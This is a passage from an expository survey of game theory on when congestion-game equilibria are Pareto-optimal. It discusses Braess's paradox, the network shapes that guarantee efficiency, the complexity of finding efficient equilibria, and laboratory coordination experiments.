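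However, the even split does not minimise total driving time. If 500 drivers used the new road and the rest split evenly, the 500 would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, and the average would fall from 65 to about 64.7.

### Taking turns

*Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium* (Milchtaich, 2006) gives an example without a shortcut. Visitors to a seaside town choose between two beaches on Saturday and again on Sunday, so a "route" is a pair of choices. If a fraction $x$ of the visitors go to the North Beach, each of them loses $2x$ in enjoyment. If a fraction $x$ go to the South Beach, which is farther away but longer, each of them loses $2+x$. Since the loss at the North Beach is never more than 2, everyone goes there on both days, and each visitor loses 4 in total. If half of them went south on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each would lose only $1+2.5=3.5$.

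On a single day, the equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal, because anyone who went to the South Beach would have a cost above 2. Over two days, a visitor can make up for a trip to the South Beach on one day by going to a less crowded North Beach on the other. Two games with efficient equilibria can therefore combine into a game with an inefficient equilibrium. The numbers are the same with just two visitors.

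### Network shapes that guarantee efficiency

Milchtaich determines which network shapes rule out such outcomes whatever the delays on the links. In the model, all users travel from one origin to one destination, and delays never fall as traffic rises. The users form a continuum, so no single user noticeably affects traffic.

A network is series-parallel if we can build it from single links by repeatedly joining two networks end to end or side by side. The seaside network is series-parallel, but Braess's network is not. Braess's paradox occurs if raising the delays on some links would reduce everyone's total delay in equilibrium. Closing a road is an extreme way to raise its delay. Milchtaich proves that when users are identical, the paradox never occurs in a series-parallel network but occurs for some delays in every other network.

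The proof compares the equilibria before and after an increase in delays. In a series-parallel network, some route made up entirely of links in use after the increase has at least as much traffic on every link as before. The route's travel time cannot have fallen, since both traffic and delays are at least as high. Its travel time was at least the equilibrium travel time before the increase and equals the new equilibrium travel time afterwards, so the new equilibrium travel time cannot be lower than the old one. Braess's network has no such route, because closing the new road reduces traffic on both narrow roads, and each of the old routes includes one of them.

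The theorem covers changes to single links but not to combinations of links. If a rule prevented visitors from going to the North Beach on both days, their equilibrium cost would fall from 4 to 3.5, even though the network is series-parallel.

Guaranteeing Pareto-optimality requires the stricter condition that the network has linearly independent routes, meaning that each route has a link that no other route uses. We can build any such network by joining networks side by side and adding single links at either end. In these networks, every equilibrium is weakly Pareto-optimal, and it is strongly Pareto-optimal if delays strictly increase with traffic. In every other network, some strictly increasing delays lead to an equilibrium that is not even weakly Pareto-optimal.

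Milchtaich treats the links in Braess's network as two-way and lets delays depend on direction, so a one-way road has a prohibitive delay in the other direction. This adds a fourth route, O–V–U–D. Each of the other three routes would otherwise have a link that no other route uses, but with the fourth included, none does.

If routes are linearly independent, any change in traffic gives some route more users without reducing traffic on any part of it. The delay on that route was already at least as long as the equilibrium delay, so its users now face at least that delay. If delays strictly increase with traffic, they face a longer one, because the link that only this route uses has become busier. In the seaside example, taking turns increases traffic only on the South Beach. Nobody goes there on both days, so everyone benefits from a less crowded North Beach.

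An example that goes back to Arthur Pigou in 1920 shows why strictly increasing delays matter. One road always takes an hour, and another takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the second road, and the trip takes an hour. If half the drivers moved to the first road, their trip would still take an hour, but the others would need only half an hour. The equilibrium is therefore weakly but not strongly Pareto-optimal. If the first road slowed down even slightly with traffic, the drivers who moved would need more than an hour, and the equilibrium would be strongly Pareto-optimal.

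Linear independence is also sufficient when users differ in how much they mind congestion or in which routes they prefer. With strictly increasing delays, every equilibrium is then super-strong. In the previous section, two players each occupied the other's preferred resource, and neither could gain by moving alone. This cannot happen in a continuum, because one extra user adds no congestion, so a user who would gain from a swap would also gain by moving alone.

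However, a series-parallel network can still have Braess's paradox when users differ. If the North Beach turned away half of the visitors on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, every visitor's cost would fall from 4 to 3.5. *Network Characterizations for Excluding Braess's Paradox* (Chen, Diao and Hu, 2016) describes the networks that rule out the paradox when users travel between several pairs of places.

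The form of the delays can also guarantee efficiency, whatever the shape of the network. Milchtaich notes that this happens if every link has a delay of the form $\alpha x^\beta$, where $\alpha$ can vary between links but $\beta>0$ is the same for all of them. The total delay on a link is then $\alpha x^{\beta+1}$, and extra traffic increases it at the rate $(\beta+1)\alpha x^\beta$, which is $\beta+1$ times the delay for each user of that link. This factor is the same on every link, so the fastest route for a user also adds least to the total delay. Equilibria therefore minimise total delay. Braess's example falls outside this class because its narrow roads have $\beta=1$ and its wide ones have constant delays.

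### Finitely many drivers

Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone studied finite numbers of identical players, first in general congestion games in 1997 and then in networks of one-way links. Their condition concerns what they call a bad configuration of three routes. The first route uses a link $e_1$ that the second does not, the second uses a link $e_2$ that the first does not, and the third uses both. In Braess's network, the third route is the one along the new road, which uses both narrow roads, while each old route uses only one. In the seaside town, going north on both days corresponds to the third route.

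Milchtaich summarises the results of Holzman and Law-Yone's *Network structure and strong equilibrium in route selection games* (2003). If all players have the same origin and destination and the network has no bad configuration, every pure equilibrium is strong, and so weakly Pareto-optimal. If the network has a bad configuration, then for any number of players from two upwards there are delays for which no equilibrium is even weakly Pareto-optimal.

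Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, use the term "extension-parallel" for networks that satisfy the condition. They prove that every pure equilibrium on such a network is still strong if players have different origins and destinations.

With finitely many players, strictly increasing delays do not guarantee strong Pareto-optimality. The two jobs on the fast machine in the first section are like two drivers on the faster of two parallel roads. Either driver could switch roads without a longer delay, and the other would then travel faster. With a continuum of drivers, such a tie does not prevent strong Pareto-optimality, because any group large enough to speed up one road by leaving it would slow down the other.

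The table summarises the results for delays that never fall as traffic rises. In the first four rows, every network outside the class has some delays for which the guarantee fails.

| Players | Network | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Continuum, identical | Series-parallel | No Braess's paradox |
| Continuum, identical | Linearly independent routes | Every equilibrium is weakly Pareto-optimal, and strongly if delays strictly increase |
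| Continuum, different | Linearly independent routes | Every equilibrium is weakly Pareto-optimal, and super-strong if delays strictly increase |
| Finite, identical | Extension-parallel | Every pure equilibrium is strong, and so weakly Pareto-optimal |
| Finite, different | Any with at least two routes | None |

Links may instead become cheaper as more players use them, for instance because the players share the construction cost. In that case, if all players have the same origin and destination, they can all take the route that is cheapest when everyone shares it. No profile gives any player a lower cost, so this is a super-strong equilibrium in every network. Other equilibria may be worse. In an example by Holzman and Monderer, two players choose between two links, each of which costs 2 for a single user. If both players choose the same link, each has a cost of 0 on the first link or 1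 on the second. Sharing the second link is an equilibrium, but both players would be better off sharing the first. If players have the same origin but different destinations, only series-parallel networks always have a strong equilibrium.

If costs rise on some links and fall on others as more players use them, two parallel links are enough for a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the first link costs a single user 0 and two users 2 each, while the second costs a single user 3 and two users 1 each. Both players choose the first link at a cost of 2 each, although the second would cost them only 1 each if they both used it.

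### When only the worst link matters

The speed of a data connection often depends mainly on the most congested link along its path. In a bottleneck game, a player's cost is therefore the highest delay on any single link of its route, rather than the sum of the delays. With this cost, the new road in Braess's network helps everyone. Each driver's highest delay is 45 minutes on the old routes but 40 on O–U–V–D, even when everyone uses it.

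Harks and colleagues (2009) study these games when delays never fall as more players join a link. They again compare lists of the players' costs, sorted from highest to lowest. A game has the lexicographical improvement property if the sorted list gets lower whenever a group of players deviates and every member strictly benefits. The general definition also allows lists of other quantities that depend on the strategy profile, but the efficiency results use the players' costs.

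To see why bottleneck games have the property, suppose a group deviates and every member gains. Let $c$ be the highest cost of any member before the deviation.

1. All members now have costs below $c$, so no member uses a link with a delay of $c$ or more.
2. Such a link has gained no users, so its delay has not risen.
3. Any player whose cost is now $c$ or more is therefore an outsider whose cost was at least as high before.
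4. At least one member had cost $c$ and no longer does, so the sorted list is lower.

A finite game has a profile with the lowest possible list. No group can profitably deviate from this profile, because doing so would lower the list further, so it is a strong equilibrium. It is also strongly Pareto-optimal, for the same reason as in the previous section. The proof resembles the one for users who choose routes under progressive filling, but uses costs instead of stopping times.

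For example, suppose the delay on each link equals the number of connections that use it. Connection 1 can use links $x$ and $y$ together or link $z$ alone. Connection 2 can use $x$ and $z$ together or $y$ alone. The table shows their costs.

| | Connection 2 on $x$ and $z$ | Connection 2 on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Connection 1 on $x$ and $y$** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Connection 1 on $z$** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

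The top left cell is an equilibrium, because a connection that switched alone would still share a link. But it is not even weakly Pareto-optimal. If both connections switched, the list would fall from $(2,2)$ to $(1,1)$, the lowest in the game.

Harks and colleagues prove that at least one strong equilibrium is strongly Pareto-optimal, but others need not be. With three drivers, their example has the routes S–A–T, S–B–T and S–B–A–T, and each driver's cost is the largest delay on their route. The roads S–A and A–T have no delay for up to two drivers and a delay of 1 for three. The road S–B has a delay of 1 for one driver and 2 for more. Let the other two roads have no delay. If two drivers take S–A–T and the third takes S–B–T, their costs are 0, 0 and 1. If the third driver takes S–B–A–T instead, that driver's cost is still 1, but A–T now carries all three, so the others' costs rise to 1.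 This second outcome is also a strong equilibrium, but it is not strongly Pareto-optimal.

This second profile is still a strong equilibrium. The first two drivers can gain only if one of them or the third driver stops using A–T. The third driver can gain only by taking S–A–T, but then another driver would have to use S–B and would not gain. The second profile's list is $(1,1,1)$, while the first profile has the lowest list, $(1,0,0)$.

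Contrary to their claim, Harks and colleagues' results do not carry over to super-strong equilibria. Feldman and Tennenholtz's game with three players and two resources has no super-strong equilibrium, and it is a bottleneck game in which every route has one link. The proof fails when members of a deviating group may be indifferent, because the deviation described in the previous section leaves the sorted list at $(2,2,1)$.

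The profile with the lowest list also minimizes the highest player cost, but its total cost can be high. With $n$ players, its total cost is at most $n$ times the minimum. Harks and colleagues show that the total cost of the best strong equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to this bound in games with the lexicographical improvement property. Lists can also be compared using a single number, $\sum_i c_i^M$, if the power $M$ is large enough for the highest costs to dominate the sum. For example, the list $(2,2,2)$ is lower than $(3,1,1)$. With $M=1$, which gives total cost, the sums are 6 and 5, which reverses the order. With $M=3$, they are 24 and 29, which agrees with the order of the lists.

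### How much Pareto-optimality saves

An equilibrium's price of anarchy is the ratio of its total cost to the minimum possible. Chien and Sinclair (2009), in *Strong and Pareto Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, study this ratio for strong and for Pareto-optimal equilibria. Hoefer and Skopalik report that such equilibria can be significantly more efficient than others in congestion games where costs are sums of delays. The benefit of Pareto-optimality depends on which players share the network.

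With a continuum of identical users, strong Pareto-optimality does not improve the worst-case ratio of the average travel time in equilibrium to the lowest possible average. Milchtaich notes that this ratio is at most $4/3$ for linear delays and that, for many classes of delays, two parallel links are enough to reach the worst case. Two parallel links have linearly independent routes, so their equilibria are strongly Pareto-optimal if delays strictly increase. In Pigou's example, the average trip takes an hour in equilibrium but could take 45 minutes, a ratio of $4/3$. If the road with a constant travel time instead slows down very slightly with traffic, the equilibrium becomes strongly Pareto-optimal, and the ratio remains almost the same.

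*Pareto efficiency and approximate pareto efficiency in routing and load balancing games* (Aumann and Dombb, 2010) introduces a measure of how far an inefficient equilibrium is from being Pareto-optimal, and bounds it for routing with a continuum of users and for jobs on machines. A natural measure is the largest factor by which all costs could fall together. In the Braess example it is $80/65\approx1.23$. For linear delays and a continuum of users, this factor cannot exceed $4/3$, since total cost would fall by at least the same factor. It reaches $4/3$ if the wide roads take 40 minutes, because the two times are then 80 and 60 minutes.

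With finitely many players and linear delays, George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias proved in 2005 that total cost in a pure equilibrium is at most $5/2$ times the minimum. This bound is tight. Suppose the delay on each link equals its load, and three players each choose between two options:

| Player | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $g_1,h_1$ | $g_2,h_2,h_3$ |
| 2 | $g_2,h_2$ | $g_3,h_1,h_3$ |
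| 3 | $g_3,h_3$ | $g_1,h_1,h_2$ |

If everyone takes the short option, each player's cost is 2. If everyone takes the long option, each player's cost is $1+2+2=5$. Everyone taking the long option is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would still have a cost of $2+3=5$. All three would gain by switching together, so the equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal.

But the equilibrium becomes strongly Pareto-optimal if we add one link, with a delay of 0.01 per user, to every short option, and a fourth player who always uses this link. Any switch to a short option now hurts the fourth player, so no profile dominates the equilibrium. The total cost at equilibrium is 15.01, compared with 6.16 if the first three players all switched, and the ratio approaches $5/2$ as the delay on the new link approaches zero. The same change works for any pure equilibrium of any congestion game, so even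 strong Pareto-optimality does not improve the worst case when players can have different routes. A strong equilibrium is harder to obtain this way, because in the example the first three players can still gain by switching together, even though this hurts the fourth.

Pareto-optimality can help considerably if all players can choose from the same routes. Suppose delays are polynomials of degree $p$ with non-negative coefficients, so doubling the load multiplies a link's delay by at most $2^p$. Let $A$ be the average cost in the profile with the lowest total cost.

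1. More than half of the players have a cost of at most $2A$ in that profile. If everyone used these players' routes, with at most two players in place of each, no load would more than double and nobody would pay more than $2^{p+1}A$.
2. If an equilibrium is weakly Pareto-optimal, at least one player therefore pays at most $2^{p+1}A$ in it.
3. Any other player could copy that player's route, which would add at most one user to each link and so multiply its delay by at most $2^p$. In equilibrium, nobody can therefore pay more than $2^{2p+1}A$.

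Total cost is thus at most $2^{2p+1}$ times the minimum. For linear delays this bound is 8, which is weaker than the general bound of $5/2$, but for large $p$ it is much better than the general bound. *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in series-parallel network congestion games* gives the ordinary price of anarchy in general networks as $p^{\Theta(p)}$, meaning $p$ raised to a power proportional to $p$, which exceeds $2^{2p+1}$ when $p$ is large enough.

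In extension-parallel networks, every pure equilibrium is weakly Pareto-optimal and minimises the highest cost to any player. The worst ratio in these networks grows only in proportion to $p/\ln p$.

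## How hard it is to find or recognise an efficient equilibrium

In this section, an efficient equilibrium is a pure equilibrium that is strongly Pareto-optimal. A game may have one that nobody can find. There are three separate tasks: deciding whether an efficient equilibrium exists, checking whether a given profile is one, and computing one. In some games, one of these tasks is easy and another is hard.

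### Searching the payoff table

Suppose a table lists every player's payoff at every profile. Two steps then find all the efficient equilibria:

1. For each profile and each player, compare the player's payoff with what it would get by changing its own choice. Keep the profile if no player would gain.
2. Compare each remaining profile with every other profile in the table, and discard it if one of them dominates it.

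This completes all three tasks in at most about $2nK^2$ comparisons for $n$ players and $K$ profiles, which is polynomial in the size of the table. Gottlob and colleagues note that searching the table can also find all strong equilibria. If every player has at least two strategies, the table has at least $2^n$ profiles, so there are fewer groups of players to check than profiles.

The table can be far larger than the shortest description of the game. If 50 drivers each choose between two roads, the table has $2^{50}$ profiles, or about $10^{15}$, but 100 numbers fully describe the game, namely the delay on each road for each load from 1 to 50. A search that takes time polynomial in the size of the table therefore takes time exponential in the size of this description. Some games with short descriptions still have fast algorithms, such as the matching method for games where each player picks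 one resource and the iterated algorithm for the capacity game. For others, there is good evidence that no fast algorithm exists.

That evidence uses three classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly check a proof of any "yes" answer and a fast algorithm for the problem would also yield one for every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked this way. A problem is co-NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy includes problems about whether some choice works against every possible response. Most researchers believe these problems are harder still.

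A single profitable move or dominating profile proves that a profile is not an efficient equilibrium, so the problem of recognising an efficient equilibrium is in co-NP. Deciding whether one exists can be harder, because it combines a search for a candidate profile with a search for a profitable move or dominating profile that rules the candidate out.

Checking whether an equilibrium meets a social welfare target needs no second search, since one can add up the players' payoffs. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, finds a similar difference in games where players repeatedly move at the same time. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists that meets a welfare condition is no harder than deciding whether one exists within given bounds on individual payoffs. For Pareto-optimality, Bhaduri's upper bound on the complexity is possibly higher,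 except for two types of objective.

### Anonymous games

In an anonymous game, a player's cost depends on its own choice and on how many players choose each option, but not on which players choose it. Different players can have different cost functions. Hoefer and Skopalik study these games when the number of options is fixed and the number of players can grow.

Recognition is easy in this case. With $n$ players and $k$ options there are at most $(n+1)^k$ load profiles, and Hoefer and Skopalik's matching test checks for each one whether every player could be better off at those loads. This tests for weak Pareto-optimality, but a small change adapts it to the strong notion. The adapted test connects each player to every slot where its cost would be no higher than now, then finds the perfect matching with the lowest total cost. If that total is below the current one, the matching makes at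 least one player better off and none worse off. Since the test covers all load profiles, it also finds improvements in which an indifferent player's move changes the loads.

Deciding whether an efficient equilibrium exists, however, is strongly NP-complete. "Strongly" means the problem stays hard even when all its numbers are small. The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT into a game. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

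In the version of the game for strong equilibria, each of the formula's $n$ variables has a "true" player and a "false" player. If exactly $n$ of these players choose On and the other $n$ choose Off, those who choose On each have cost 2 and those who choose Off each have cost 1. Otherwise, these players all have cost 3. The players who choose On represent the values of the variables.

Costs in an anonymous game cannot depend on which players choose On, so a violated clause has to be detected another way. Clause $j$ has $10j$ helpers, who normally have a cost of 2 each. If the clause is violated, its helpers and the three players on On who violate it can move together to the option False, where each has a cost of 1. False then has $10j+3$ players, and this number identifies the clause.

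For example, suppose the first clause is "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" and the "false" players of all three variables are on On. These three and the ten helpers can all gain by moving to False. If the "true" player of $x_1$ is on On instead, its cost on False would be 4, and the "false" player's cost on Off is already only 1, so the group is one player short. Other helpers detect a variable whose two players are both on On in the same way.

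The last two players are the prisoners, who choose between Cooperate and Defect. If nobody is on False, each has a cost of 5 either way. If somebody is on False, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each has a cost of 2 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector has a cost of 1 and the other prisoner a cost of 4. A prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, so no profile with anyone on False can be a strong equilibrium. Adding the prisoners ensures that the game has a strong equilibrium exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Without them, a group that moved to False might stay there, and the game could have a strong equilibrium even if the formula had no solution.

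Hoefer and Skopalik extend this to weakly Pareto-optimal equilibria with two cost reductions. When at least one player is on False, the cost to every player not on False falls by 0.2. When both prisoners cooperate, the cost to everyone except the prisoners falls by 0.1. These reductions should make every player gain when a group moves to False, but with the printed costs some players don't gain. Once three players leave On, the split is no longer even, and those still on On or Off each have a cost of almost 3.

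Two changes repair the proof. The first keeps the costs of On and Off at 2 and 1, before discounts, when $n$ players are on Off and a group of the right size, including the two or three players missing from On, has gone to False. The second raises the lowest cost on False for the variables' players from 1 to 1.2, so that no player on Off would move to False. With these changes, the game has a strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium if the formula can be satisfied, and otherwise no equilibrium is even weakly Pareto-optimal. Deciding whether an equilibrium of either kind exists is therefore NP-complete.

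The problem is easy if all players have the same cost function, because then only the loads matter. With 100 players and three options, there are 5,151 load profiles to check instead of $3^{100}$ strategy profiles. The problem is also easy if the number of player types is fixed, because it is enough to count how many players of each type choose each option.

### Two drivers on a row of parallel roads

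In congestion games, recognising an efficient equilibrium can be hard even with two players. Hoefer and Skopalik use a network of stages in a row, each with an upper and a lower road, and both players travel from one end to the other. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $b$ be positive whole numbers, $M$ a large number, and $\varepsilon$ a number between 0 and 1.

| | Upper road, one driver | Upper road, two drivers | Lower road |
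|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage $i$** | $M-a_i$ | $M$ | $M+a_i$ |
| **Final stage** | $M-b-\varepsilon$ | $M$ | $M+b-\varepsilon$ |

The upper road is always faster, so the only equilibrium is for both drivers to take every upper road. Each then has a delay of $(m+1)M$.

Their combined delay can fall only if they separate at the final stage, which saves $2\varepsilon$. The driver on the lower road there loses $b-\varepsilon$ and needs compensation. Separating at stage $i$ provides some by moving a delay of $a_i$ from one driver to the other. The drivers can therefore improve on the equilibrium exactly when they can make $b$ by adding some of the numbers $a_i$ and subtracting others. Take $a_1=3$, $a_2=5$, $b=2$, $M=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$:

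| | Each driver in equilibrium | Driver 1 after the change | Driver 2 after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | 100 | 103 (lower) | 97 (upper) |
| **Stage 2** | 100 | 95 (upper) | 105 (lower) |
| **Final stage** | 100 | 101.5 (lower) | 97.5 (upper) |
| **Total** | 300 | 299.5 | 299.5 |

This works because $5-3=2$. With $b=4$ there would be no such combination, and the equilibrium would be efficient.

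Deciding whether a combination exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the equilibrium is efficient is co-NP-hard. The game has no other equilibrium, so deciding whether an efficient one exists is also co-NP-hard, even though finding the equilibrium is easy. Hoefer and Skopalik state the result for weak Pareto-optimality, but it also holds for strong Pareto-optimality. If neither driver loses and one gains, the compensation must be within $\varepsilon$ of $b$. Since the compensation and $b$ are whole numbers, they must be equal, so both drivers gain.

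The two-player result relies on numbers with many digits, because with small numbers one can tabulate all the sums the drivers could reach. With many players, Hoefer and Skopalik prove that recognising a strong equilibrium is hard even if the numbers are small. They use a similar network and the problem of dividing numbers into triples with equal sums. Every player takes part in the improving deviation and gains from it, so the same construction shows that recognition and existence are hard for both notions of Pareto-optimality.

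### Players who depend on only a few others

Gottlob and colleagues study games in which each player's payoff depends on a small number of other players, called its neighbours. A separate payoff table for each player describes such a game compactly. With three neighbours and three actions per player, each table has 81 entries, however many players there are.

Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even when each player has at most three neighbours. Checking whether a given equilibrium is strong is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Checking for a "Pareto Nash equilibrium" is also co-NP-complete, but that definition compares an equilibrium only with other equilibria.

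A simple game shows that strong Pareto-optimality is hard to recognise too. Take a 3-SAT formula in which each variable is in at most three clauses, and which does not split into parts with no variables in common. Each variable and each clause has a player, and a clause's neighbours are its variables. Every player can rest. Instead of resting, a variable's player can choose true or false, and a clause's player can work. The payoffs are:

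- 0 for a player who rests while all its neighbours rest;
- 1 for an active player whose neighbours are all active, provided that, if the player is a clause, their values satisfy it;
- −1 in all other cases.

Everyone resting is an equilibrium. If another profile dominated it, some player would be active and get 1, so its neighbours would be active too, then their neighbours, and eventually everyone, and every clause would be true. The resting equilibrium is therefore efficient exactly when the formula has no solution, so recognising an efficient equilibrium is co-NP-hard.

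This game always has an efficient equilibrium, in which everyone gets 1 if the formula has a solution and everyone rests if it doesn't. Deciding whether an efficient equilibrium exists is therefore trivial, but computing one is as hard as 3-SAT, because the result would show whether the formula has a solution.

These problems are often easier when the pattern of dependence among players resembles a tree. For such games, Gottlob and colleagues find a pure equilibrium, if one exists, by passing lists of compatible choices from the leaves of the tree to its root. They then obtain a Pareto Nash equilibrium by selecting the best remaining choice for the player at the root.

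The same technique can test whether a profile is strongly Pareto-optimal. For each player in turn, it searches for another profile that gives that player more and everyone else at least their current payoff. Gottlob and colleagues prove that on trees, checking whether a profile is a strong equilibrium becomes easy, but deciding whether one exists remains NP-complete. All of this assumes that the players' payoff tables are small. If one player's payoff can depend on everybody through a formula, even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete on a tree.

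### Randomised strategies

If players can randomise, the problem is hard even when the full payoff table is given. In *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, Conitzer and Sandholm prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that is strongly Pareto-optimal among all probability distributions over outcomes.

The proof starts with a formula with $n$ variables. In the game built from it, a player can name a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, or a clause, or play a fallback action $f$. If both players name literals, each gets $n-1$ unless the literals contradict each other. A player who names a variable or a clause gets $n$ if the other player names a literal that does not belong to it, and 0 if the literal does belong to it.

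If both players pick at random from $n$ literals that satisfy the formula, one for each variable, each gets $n-1$. A player who names a variable instead gets $n$ with probability $(n-1)/n$ and otherwise 0, which also averages $n-1$. Naming a clause averages no more than that, because at least one of the $n$ literals belongs to it. If the literals violated some clause, naming that clause would give $n$ every time, so the players would not be in equilibrium. The only other equilibrium is for both to play $f$, which gives each a tiny payoff. An efficient equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Since the payoff from $f$ can be as small as we like, no fast algorithm can even approximate the highest social welfare in equilibrium unless P = NP, meaning that every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

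This hardness depends on exact payoff values. In two-player games, super-strong equilibria are the same as strongly Pareto-optimal ones. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, show that if both players randomise in such an equilibrium, all the outcomes that can occur must lie on one straight line when plotted by the two players' payoffs. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, these outcomes all coincide at $(n-1,n-1)$. Small random changes to the payoffs would move them off a common line, and the equilibrium would no longer be efficient. After such changes, an algorithm can search for super-strong equilibria in polynomial expected time.

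With three players, an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, so one cannot always write it down exactly as a proof. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a three-player game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the same question as open when every payoff is 0 or 1. Greco and Scarcello (2012) show in *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* that, for sparse games in which players may randomise, deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is at least as hard as any problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

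### Minimising the gain from deviating

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, replace strong equilibrium with a relaxation that always exists. Instead of requiring that no group can gain by deviating, they make the largest gain as small as possible. A mediator draws a profile $s$ from a probability distribution $\pi$, and $\mathcal C$ is the set of groups that are able to deviate. The problem is to find the $\pi$ that minimises

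$$\max_{K\in\mathcal C}\ \max_{t_K}\ \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi}\big[u_i(t_K,s_{-K})-u_i(s)\big].$$

This is the highest average gain per member that any group can achieve. Liu and colleagues use the average because they assume members can share their gains.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Mutual defection has a value of 0.4 because both players would gain that much by cooperating, and mutual cooperation has the same value because either player could gain that much by defecting alone. The lowest possible value is 0.1, which the mediator achieves by tossing a coin to decide which player defects. This raises the players' total payoff from 0.4 in equilibrium to 1.0. But the result is neither an equilibrium nor Pareto-optimal, because each player could gain 0.1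 by always defecting, and both would get 0.6 instead of 0.5 if they cooperated.

If the group of all players belongs to $\mathcal C$, a value of zero or less means that $\pi$ maximises social welfare. In the first section's common-resource game, the strongly Pareto-optimal equilibrium with nine users has a value of at least 0.16, because the ten players would get 1.6 more in total with five users.

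To compute a solution, Liu and colleagues set up a zero-sum game between a correlator, who picks profiles, and a deviator, who picks a group and its deviation. In each round, each player chooses what would have done best against the other's past choices, after adding random noise. The average of the correlator's choices over $T$ rounds approaches the optimum, with error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$.

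Each round requires a search over exponentially many profiles. To shorten the search, the algorithm uses a graph that connects two players if both affect the payoff of some player. It divides the graph into small overlapping parts arranged in a tree, solves each part for every combination of choices in the overlap, and combines the solutions. If players have at most $A$ actions, the time per round is proportional to $A^{w+1}$, where $w$ is the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. The time is also proportional to the number of groups in $\mathcal C$. This number is manageable if $\mathcal C$ contains only single players and the group of everyone, but exponential if it contains every group.

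Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the base of the exponential dependence on treewidth below $A$ if, as many researchers conjecture, solving satisfiability problems takes essentially as long as trying every assignment. In compactly described games, the problem is NP-hard to approximate closely even if players can deviate only individually.

A variant replaces the average gain in a group with its smallest gain, which is closer to the original idea of a strong equilibrium. Approximating the minimum to within $1/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of players, is then NP-hard even when the number of profiles is only polynomial in $N$. With average gains, a linear program solves games of that size efficiently.

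The dependence on treewidth is a serious limitation when players share resources. Any two drivers who can use the same road can affect each other's delay, so the graph connects them. If all 50 drivers in the earlier example can use either road, every pair is connected and the treewidth is 49. The time per round is then at least proportional to $2^{50}$, the number of profiles in the full payoff table.

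## Whether players reach an efficient equilibrium by trial and error

Players may not reach the equilibrium they all prefer, even when no other outcome would give any of them a higher payoff. People have failed to reach such equilibria in laboratory experiments, and theorists have designed learning rules that are better at reaching them under certain conditions.

### People in a minimum-effort game

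Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had seven groups of 14 to 16 students play the same game for ten rounds. Each student chose an effort $e_i$ from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

$$0.60+0.20\,\min_j e_j-0.10\,e_i .$$

After each round, the students learned only the lowest effort in their group.

Any outcome in which all students choose the same effort is an equilibrium. A student who chooses a higher effort than the rest pays for it without raising the minimum, and a student who lowers effort by one step saves 10 cents but loses 20. Everyone earns \$1.30 if all choose 7 and \$0.70 if all choose 1. Since \$1.30 is the highest payoff in the game, the equilibrium at 7 is super-strong.

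In the first round, 31% of the students chose 7 and only 2% chose 1, but no group had a minimum above 4. The minimum soon fell to 1 in every group and stayed there. By the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1.

A student in a large group may give up on choosing 7 even if they think each of the others will probably choose it. Suppose a group has 15 members and each of the other 14 independently chooses 7 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Choosing 7 then earns $0.10+1.20\,p^{14}$ on average, while choosing 1 always earns 0.70, so choosing 7 is better only if $p$ is above 95%. With just one other player, $p$ only has to be above 50%.

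Van Huyck and colleagues' other treatments fit this explanation. Most students chose 7 when effort was free, but effort collapsed again when the experimenters restored the cost. Most pairs who played together over repeated rounds reached 7 even though effort was costly.

Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, compares the outcomes with the biologist John Maynard Smith's concept of evolutionary stability, which depends on whether a few players who behave differently would do better than the rest. If everyone chooses 7 and one student drops to 1, that student earns \$0.70 and the others only \$0.10. That student is worse off than before but better off than everyone else, so low effort spreads by imitation. If everyone chooses 1 and one student tries 7, that student earns \$0.10 and the others still earn \$0.70.

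### What raises effort

Goeree and Holt had pairs of players choose efforts between 110 and 170. Each player earned the lower of the two efforts minus $c$ times their own effort, and met a new partner each round. Average effort ended up much higher with $c=0.25$ than with $c=0.75$, although both values of $c$ give the same equilibria.

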